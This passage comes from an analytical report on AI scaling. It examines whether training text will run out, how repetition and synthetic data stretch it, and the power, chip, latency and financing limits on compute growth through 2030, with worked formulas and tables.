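The Anthropic study cannot confirm METR's fit to OpenAI's losses, because it concerns models' abilities after all training and shows an acceleration of about twofold that began some months earlier. But it does make a purely accidental bend in OpenAI's losses less plausible, since a second developer's progress sped up at around the same time by a different measure.

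### Data that would settle the matter

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, in a statement that Zvi reproduces. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable, and Suleyman puts it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training data other than OpenAI's can therefore also produce a low loss on this code. One model's loss can't show a rate of improvement, but losses for Microsoft's earlier models would show whether its progress also changed pace in early 2026, which would point to a cause shared across the industry, or continued steadily through the years when OpenAI's paused.

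Suleyman also suggests reporting bits per byte, which is the total penalty divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. That would remove the effect of the tokenizer. If OpenAI published this measure for all 13 models, on ordinary prose and several collections of code, readers could tell how much of the bend is an artefact.

Separating catch-up from better methods requires knowing each model's pretraining compute and the date its training ended, because models trained in different periods can be released close together. OpenAI could also do small training runs with its 2023 and 2026 recipes, using equal compute for both at each of several sizes. This would measure the efficiency gain directly and give an estimate of the floor. Measuring AI's contribution would require a record of which design changes came from AI systems and how much compute each one saved.

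The next models will provide evidence even if OpenAI publishes nothing else about the old ones. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months at the pace of 2026, but in more than three years at the earlier pace. A continued rapid fall would be hard to explain as catch-up. A slowdown would be ambiguous, because the loss also falls more slowly as it nears the floor, and because developers might hold back deliberately. Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better.

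## Whether training data runs out

Developers need more text as well as more compute to keep lowering the loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute calls for about three times the text, and people have published only a finite amount of text.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the estimate that later papers usually cite, and they revised it in 2024. They took Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and put it at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central figures give

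250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three figures are uncertain, the number of pages most of all. The team varied them together in a simulation and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also estimated how much text internet users write each year and summed the estimates to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total is an upper bound because it includes text that search engines cannot reach.

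Much of this text is of little use for training. Based on earlier filtering experiments, the team believed that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But developers can train a model on good text more than once, which the team treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

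The team then projected demand in two ways and averaged the results. One projection extended the historical trend, in which training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other started from expected compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so C = 6ND becomes

D = √(20C/6)

The combined projection is that developers will use the full stock of training data in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run would by then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would reach the full stock about a year earlier.

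The date when training data runs out depends much more on how fast demand grows than on how much data exists. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock of data delays that date by less than ten months, and a stock ten times as large delays it by 2.6 years. Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly another 1,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using them would delay the date by only about a year and a half, and they call such use a grave violation of users' privacy.

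The 2022 version of the study projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, partly on the assumption that developers needed a large share of books, papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform such collections, and that repeating text did little harm.

### Training sets in 2026

Published training sets have grown more slowly than the 2.4 times a year the forecast assumed. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate the largest sets would have reached 86 trillion by 2026. A separate Epoch AI page gives an even faster historical rate of 3.7 times a year. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports 33 trillion tokens for its larger model, which is growth of only about 1.5 times a year from Llama 3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion,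 *Motif 3* (2026) about 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) about 8.2 trillion.

The leading American companies mostly keep their token counts secret, but their compute allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that went into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 41 trillion tokens. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would imply at most 18 trillion tokens each.

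However, developers often use far more text than the rule recommends. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so its training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. For an ordinary model with that compute budget, the rule recommends about 6 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used. Dwarkesh's estimate that frontier models use tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens is therefore possible, and its upper end would already be close to the effective stock.

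Token counts can also overstate how much human text a developer has used. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on an open family of models, lists about 21.6 terabytes of training data, and only a quarter of it is web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is reasoning data, rewritten text and artificial tasks. DeepSeek doesn't name its datasets, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for its 33 trillion tokens.

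If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from the size of DeepSeek-V4's, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028. If they grew 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in late 2031. Both dates are within the original range. The slower growth might mean good text is already getting scarce, but developers have also shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would slow growth too.

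### What a fixed amount of text does to the loss

Suppose developers reach 300 trillion tokens and can find no more. With the corrected constants, the data term in the loss formula then stays at

B/D^β = 2085.43 / (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0106

This acts as a second floor on top of the irreducible loss, so the total cannot fall below E + 0.0106, or about 1.828.

The compute-optimal model for this much text has about 22 trillion parameters. Its model term is 0.0111, so its reducible loss is 0.0217. The table shows what happens if a developer uses more compute to train larger models on the same text. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce the same loss if text were plentiful.

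| Compute spent | Reducible loss | Equivalent increase with plentiful text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.0217 | 1 times |
| 10 times | 0.0155 | 6.4 times |
| 100 times | 0.0128 | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.0116 | 34 times |
| Unlimited | 0.0106 | 56 times |

The shortage has a fairly small effect at first. But by the third tenfold increase in compute, the developer gains less than it would have from a mere doubling with plentiful text. Epoch AI made a similar calculation from the Chinchilla study's scaling laws, and its curve levels off at the equivalent of about 100 times the compute.

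These numbers are a long extrapolation, because the runs used to fit the constants stopped at half a trillion tokens. With the original Chinchilla constants, the data term would be 0.031, about three times as high. The formula may also have the wrong form when text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models of five sizes trained on different amounts of text, in which the penalty for having less text grew with the size of the model. A formula that adds the two terms gives the same penalty at every size. A formula in which they interact predicted new runs better, so the penalty for very large models may be greater than the table suggests.

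Many languages are already short of text. If the same constants held for a language with 100 billion usable tokens, its data term would be 0.20, which is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

### Reading the same text again

Developers can make up for some of the shortage by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size on 178 billion different tokens once. The loss was only 0.5 percent higher with repetition. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that difference is about 3 percent of the reducible loss, or roughly the reduction that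 a fifth more compute would bring.

To describe longer repetition, the team replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of text, D′:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. D′ is close to U(1 + R) when R is small, so a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one, but D′ levels off at U(1 + R\*) as R grows. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R\* at about 15, which means that repetition could make the text worth at most about 16 times as much as a single pass.

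That constant is uncertain. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) built on the same formula and found an R\* of only 4.4 for ordinary models. The table gives the effective amount of text as a multiple of the distinct text.

| Passes over the text | With R\* = 15 | With R\* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 5.4 |

The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so multiplying it by four again counts the same benefit twice. The lower constant also makes the allowance harder to achieve, because a fivefold gain takes about 6 passes if R\* is 15 but about 12 if it is 4.4.

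Training on the same text too many times can make a model worse. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, the loss of some models, including ones that made 44 passes, began to rise partway through training. These models were overfitting, which means they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting other text. Their formula does not account for overfitting.

Developers can repeat their scarcest text without repeating the rest. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a separate number of training passes for each source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tested mixtures of a small collection, such as Swahili or mathematical text, and plentiful general text. The best number of repetitions for the small collection rose with the training budget and fell with the collection's size.

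### Training methods for scarce text

Overfitting limits how many times data can be repeated, so several teams have looked for ways to delay it. One is regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, so a pattern has to keep recurring to have a lasting effect on them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined regularization with ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained models. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single model one-eighth the size, trained to imitate the ensemble, kept 83 percent of its benefit.

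Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with a second training task. Their models also had to predict the next token from a copy of the text with some tokens hidden, which makes memorised details less useful. Adding this task lowered the loss by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion.

In sparse training, some or most of the parameters are zero at any moment, and the training program keeps changing which ones. Repeated text therefore does not keep adjusting the same parameters. Wu and colleagues found that R\* rose from 4.4 to 6.9 when half of the parameters were zero.

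Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, passed each token through the same layer many times. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. Scores rose up to 16 passes and fell slightly beyond that.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. Different tokens are hidden each time, so the model can keep learning from the same passage. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 21,345 training runs to estimate when further passes over the same data start to make the model worse. They extrapolate that a model with 10 billion parameters could read a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before that happens. This would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 100 times Chinchilla's compute for a model one-seventh the size.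 The later passes may also add very little, since the estimate covers only when harm begins.

Xu and colleagues found that diffusion's advantage came mostly from an unfair comparison. With ordinary weight decay, their diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the standard model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two were about equal.

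| Method | Scale of the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization and ensembles | 200 million tokens | Needs 5.2 times less text |
| Hidden-token exercise (Xu and colleagues) | Up to 400 million tokens and 1.4 billion parameters | Worth 1.3 times the text |
| Sparse training (Wu and colleagues) | Up to 2.6 billion tokens, with checks on models of up to 7.7 billion parameters | Repeated text can be worth up to 1.5 times as much |
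| Recursive models (Gülbahar and colleagues) | 10 million words, 28 million parameters | Average test score of 46.2 instead of 45.1 |
| Diffusion (comparison by Xu and colleagues) | 100 million tokens, up to 664 million parameters | About none over a well-regularized standard model |

Every result in the table comes from small experiments, none of which used even a ten-thousandth as much distinct text as DeepSeek-V4. The fivefold reduction in the text needed is the most promising result, and the curves fitted in that study predict that it would persist with more text, but nobody has shown this on a large model. If it did persist, text would run out just under two years later, assuming that demand grew 2.4-fold a year. The gains from different methods may also overlap, since most of the methods reduce the same memorisation.

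### Text and tasks that models generate

Developers can also create data. Having people type 70 trillion words a year would take 10 million of them working eight hours every day, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models can produce large volumes of text much more easily. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is harder to generate text from which a model can learn something new.

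This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5 percent of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and it succeeds five times on average. A program can pick out the correct answers, and the developer can train the model on them so that it succeeds more often. The new information comes from the program's checks, because without them the developer couldn't tell which answers are right.

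Practice environments apply the same idea to longer tasks. They are simulated settings in which a model acts and earns rewards for good results. An article on the news site Transformer, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing games instead of studying human ones. Kimi K2's developers trained it with reinforcement learning in both real and simulated environments.

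Some synthetic text comes from models stronger than the one being trained. A.X K2 was trained partly on such text. This method helps a company catch up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to generate text with.

Training on unchecked model output risks model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite Shumailov and others (2023), who found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost information about the original human text and produced more uniform, less realistic output. Rare material is the most vulnerable. If a phrase appears in one in a thousand sentences, a sample of a thousand generated sentences has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to pass it on to the next model. Losing rare material would be especially damaging if Michaud's theory of scaling is right, because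 it holds that large models improve mainly by learning rare things.

Villalobos and colleagues cite several teams, including Gerstgrasser and others (2024), who propose countering collapse by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it. The rare phrase then remains in every training set. Collapse is mainly a danger when each generation of data replaces the one before, and developers have no reason to throw away their human text. The added text may not be useful, however, and newly collected web pages increasingly contain unlabelled generated text. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages partly to reduce the risk of collapse.

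### Fields where answers are hard to check

Much skilled work has no quick test of success. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that a lack of data will slow AI down even in AI research, which involves skills people learn through experience, such as choosing experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. A model that learns from fewer examples would still need someone to produce those examples. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail.

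Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, says a shortage of experts limits its work building practice environments for several leading AI companies. For instance, to train models to resist malicious instructions, the company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that developers will need enormous numbers of recorded examples of expert work in every field. Simulations may not substitute for these examples, because current models don't understand messy real situations well enough to simulate them realistically.

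Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. He argues that much better learning methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than models do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson expects AI systems to find such methods in fields where they can practise easily, and then to apply them elsewhere with only a little human data to confirm that they work. He also expects spending on data to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

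The driving example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that developers are close to it. A teenager also starts the first lesson with years of experience seeing and moving. The main disagreement is about how well learning transfers between fields. If a model that has learned to learn from code and simulated tasks can pick up law or management from a few cases, scarce data in those fields will cause little delay. If each field needs its own large collection of data, progress will depend on how fast people can produce it. Neither side has a direct test at the scale that matters.

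Some delays would remain even if learning methods transferred perfectly. If a decision's outcome takes five years to appear, a developer who follows a thousand decisions at once still has to wait five years. Records of past decisions and their outcomes can shorten the wait, but only where someone kept them.

### A rising cost and a limit on some abilities

A shortage of human text is unlikely to stop the pretraining loss from falling this decade. Most training sets of known or inferred size are around a tenth of the effective stock of human text or smaller, and the loss could keep falling for a while after the text ran out. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10 percent chance that scaling would stall for lack of data, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

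A shortage of text is more likely to increase the compute needed for each improvement. With a fixed amount of text, a developer needs ten times the compute to get the improvement that 6.4 times would give if text were not limited. Ensembles and checked synthetic answers also use extra compute to make up for missing text. A lack of data would stop improvement only if developers had used up these substitutes as well, which would probably take at least another hundredfold increase in compute after the text ran out.

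The limit could come much sooner for some abilities, most likely in languages with little text and in work where good feedback is slow, private or dependent on a few experts. Models can learn part of what they need from other material. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of text, even when they tested only ordinary language tasks. Nobody knows how much of a lawyer's or manager's judgement a model could learn this way. Benchmark averages could easily hide a limit that affects only some abilities.

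## How long computing power can keep growing

More compute can make up for some of the shortage of training text, but only while developers can keep adding compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer, and buying chips that do more computation per dollar.

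### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to the same estimates. A run's cost depends on how many chips it uses and for how long, so this figure includes the growth in training time. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, which implies that spending on chips running at the same time has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

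| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips in use at once | 2.5 times | 55% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 20% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 times | 24% |

Better chips are the most dependable of these, because they add compute even when budgets stay flat. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. The gains have been uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024, then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

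Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose the release date is fixed, the run lasts T years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A longer run gives more time for computation but starts from a worse point, so its effective compute is proportional to

T · e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g

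If methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years. Epoch AI also gets 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach a limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

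### The forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the largest training run technically feasible by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. That would continue the trend of 4-fold growth a year. The analysis left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. The table gives its limits other than data, measuring chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

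| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it would allow, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but more efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer training by a factor of 3. Together these cut it by a factor of 24, so the run would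 need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 did.

The largest data centres in late 2026 are approaching one gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. This projection is based on barely two years of data. Longterm Wiki quotes a later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a power research institute, which projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

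Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. The 2024 forecast assumed that the best-supplied company would control about 10 of the 30 gigawatts of American AI capacity in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI meets that target, it will be about three years ahead of the forecast, although it also needs this power to serve customers and run experiments.

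The grid could still delay construction. In 2024, new American power plants waited an average of five years to be connected, transmission lines took about ten years, and a transformer could take two. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside one of its campuses, but two utilities challenged the arrangement, saying it avoided shared grid costs.

Money alone doesn't remove these delays, but developers can partly avoid them by using sites that already have power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting 1.43 gigawatts of capacity from five sites, built by developers who already held grid connections and permits. Gas plants take under two years to build, and the United States added a net 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. A few more gigawatts for one company therefore seem achievable, but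 growth beyond about 100 gigawatts would need an unprecedented effort.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million before the company can do the run. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, two thirds of them that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

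Some of this growth has come from switching existing factories to AI chips, which manufacturers can do only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games. In 2024 Nvidia's H100s used only about 5 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer. But Epoch AI expected output of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to grow by only 5 to 20 percent a year. Once AI chips use most of these wafers, growth will have to come mainly from new factories and better designs. Growth in new capacity has already slowed from about 6-fold in 2023, though the evidence of further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant.

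Memory may run short sooner. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, to supply data as fast as the processor can use it. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and much of the increase in output came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unsigned summary of the analyst Dylan Patel's views, predicts a worse shortage of memory than of power or processors. The summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand, but Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply.

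Shipments have kept growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Companies also need chips for work other than training. The 2024 forecast assumed that a company would devote 80 percent of its compute to training new models. Epoch AI later estimated that the industry's AI power is split roughly equally among training, experiments and running finished models. If only a third of the compute goes to training, the forecast's central chip limit falls from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still enough for the expected training run.

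Existing data centres could support a much larger training run than any publicly known. Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. If each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, 90 days of training would provide 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about seven times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. Unless developers have trained larger models in secret, the size of single runs in 2026 depends more on how companies choose to use their chips than on how many chips exist.

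### Moving data within one run

More chips do not always make training faster. Each batch of text changes the parameters, so the next batch has to wait for it. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers in order, and each layer takes a minimum time because chips must exchange results. Therefore

training time ≥ number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

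Epoch AI calculated the limit assuming batches of 60 million tokens and at least 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or about 233 million batches. A nine-month run would allow a tenth of a second per batch, enough time for about 850 layers. Such a run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers adds further delay, so the forecast's range starts at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

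Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves the model. Costs may also rise well before training reaches the limit. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a separate Epoch AI paper finds that runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on current hardware because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. That is 40 times Grok 4's compute and a tenth of the run forecast for 2030. Developers could still train beyond that size, but they would get less computation from each chip.

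Distance between data centres adds little delay to training. Light in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop around the United States. With two trips for each update, that delay would still allow 240 million updates in a 300-day run. The capacity of the links matters more. Exchanging one update for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds through a single advanced switch of 2024. But companies can add capacity by laying more fibre, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

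The ultimate physical limits are much further away. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would still use about 240,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap would take about 50 years at the 28 percent yearly improvement in efficiency that Epoch AI measured. Landauer's principle does not limit training this decade, though engineering problems would probably slow chips long before they reached the minimum.

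### When the largest run would cost 1 percent of world output

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data, puts the rise in the cost of a frontier run since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold by July 2026. A reasonable round figure for the largest run in mid-2026 is therefore $500 million. One percent of world output is a little over $1 trillion, or about 2,000 times as much. The time to reach it is

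years = ln(2,000) / ln(yearly growth in cost)

| Yearly growth in cost | Basis | Date at which one run costs 1% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Epoch AI's current estimate | Mid-2032 |
| 2.4 times | Trend since 2016, from Fattorini and colleagues | Early 2035 |
| 2 times | Tenfold increase since GPT-4 | Mid-2037 |

Halving or doubling the starting cost moves these dates by a year at most. The growth rate affects them far more. The row with the slowest growth is based on the most recent data, although the costs of many recent models are secret.

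These estimates count the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that a run uses, but someone has to buy the chips and the building outright. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion, and finds that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year. At that rate, a single site would cost $1 trillion in 2031.

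The industry's total spending will reach 1 percent of world output much sooner than spending on the largest training run will. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent. The largest training run accounts for a tiny part of that, so a company could pay for a much larger run by shifting money from other uses of compute. But the industry can't keep multiplying its total budget for much longer.

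### Who will pay

The companies that own most of the data centres are running out of cash to invest. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their operations generate in the third quarter. Further growth in computing power therefore depends increasingly on lenders.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in computing power. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom guaranteed much of the repayment on $30 billion of it. They charged 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the rest, which is last in line for repayment. About $15 billion more pays for buildings, and Google gives those lenders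 some protection. Epoch concludes that capital is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Total investment could approach $7 trillion by 2030. The Anthropic loans show that tens of billions are available, but not that trillions are. They also rely on guarantees from suppliers who profit from the same boom. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would be less able to repay the loans, and part of its guarantors' business would weaken at the same time.

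The leading developers can also grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

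If chips give 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending must grow 2.7-fold a year to keep computing power growing 4-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output, which only an economy already transformed by AI could pay for.

### If only the hardware improves

If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, better chips would still multiply compute by about 1.49 each year. A tenfold increase would then take 5.8 years instead of 1.4. The effect on the loss also depends on whether training methods keep improving.

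The table uses the corrected Chinchilla exponent and sets the reducible loss to 100 when the slowdown begins. The first two rows use the 2.7-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated.

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Reducible loss after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.7 times | 63 | 25 | 10 | 1.5 |
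| 1.49 times | 2.7 times | 78 | 48 | 29 | 2.8 |
| 1.49 times | 1.3 times | 89 | 70 | 56 | 5.9 |
| 1.49 times | None | 93 | 81 | 70 | 9.8 |

The third row allows for Gundlach's finding that most of the measured gains in efficiency appear only as developers scale up. If growth in compute slows and the scale-dependent gains shrink in proportion, the estimated improvement in efficiency falls from 2.1 times a year to about 1.3. Progress that would have taken a year and a half would then take nearly six years.

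### Whether growth will slow from 2027

Ord attributes the fast growth of recent years to small starting budgets and expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two more reasons to expect a slowdown. Investors who are unsure of their returns will tend to expand in steps, waiting for results before paying for the next one, and each step will take longer as projects get larger. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

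On the other side, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, chips and energy can probably continue to 2030. It accepts that a change in investors' mood, strict regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt the trend. Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent close to $10 billion in the third quarter.

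Both sides can be right, because the pressures take effect at different times. Companies are already building many of the sites that will open in 2027 and 2028, so growth would collapse before then only if they abandoned projects. Their plans suggest some slowing, though other projects may not be public yet. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024, but the largest known sites, from Colossus 2 in mid-2026 to Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, imply that it will double about every ten months.

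Compute growth will therefore probably slow slightly around 2027, if only because training runs will stop getting longer. This would have little effect on how fast the loss falls. If compute growth dropped from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year and efficiency kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the reducible loss would fall by 33 percent a year instead of 37 percent.

A sharper slowdown is more likely around 2030, when the leading developers will have much less room to take compute from others. Avoiding it would require far more revenue than they have now. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026 and OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February, while investment across the whole industry is nearly $1 trillion a year.

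## Where more training stops helping

Even with unlimited text and computing power, developers could not lower the loss forever, because text is not fully predictable. The floor of the loss, the maximum score on a test and a limit on ability are different things, though people often assume that models stop becoming more capable when the loss reaches its floor or scores on a well-known test level off. A model with a perfect score in school arithmetic may still predict newspaper text badly, and its score doesn't measure how much more mathematics it could learn.

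### How low the loss can go

The floor is the entropy of the text, which is the average penalty for a reader who knows the true probability pᵢ of every possible next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

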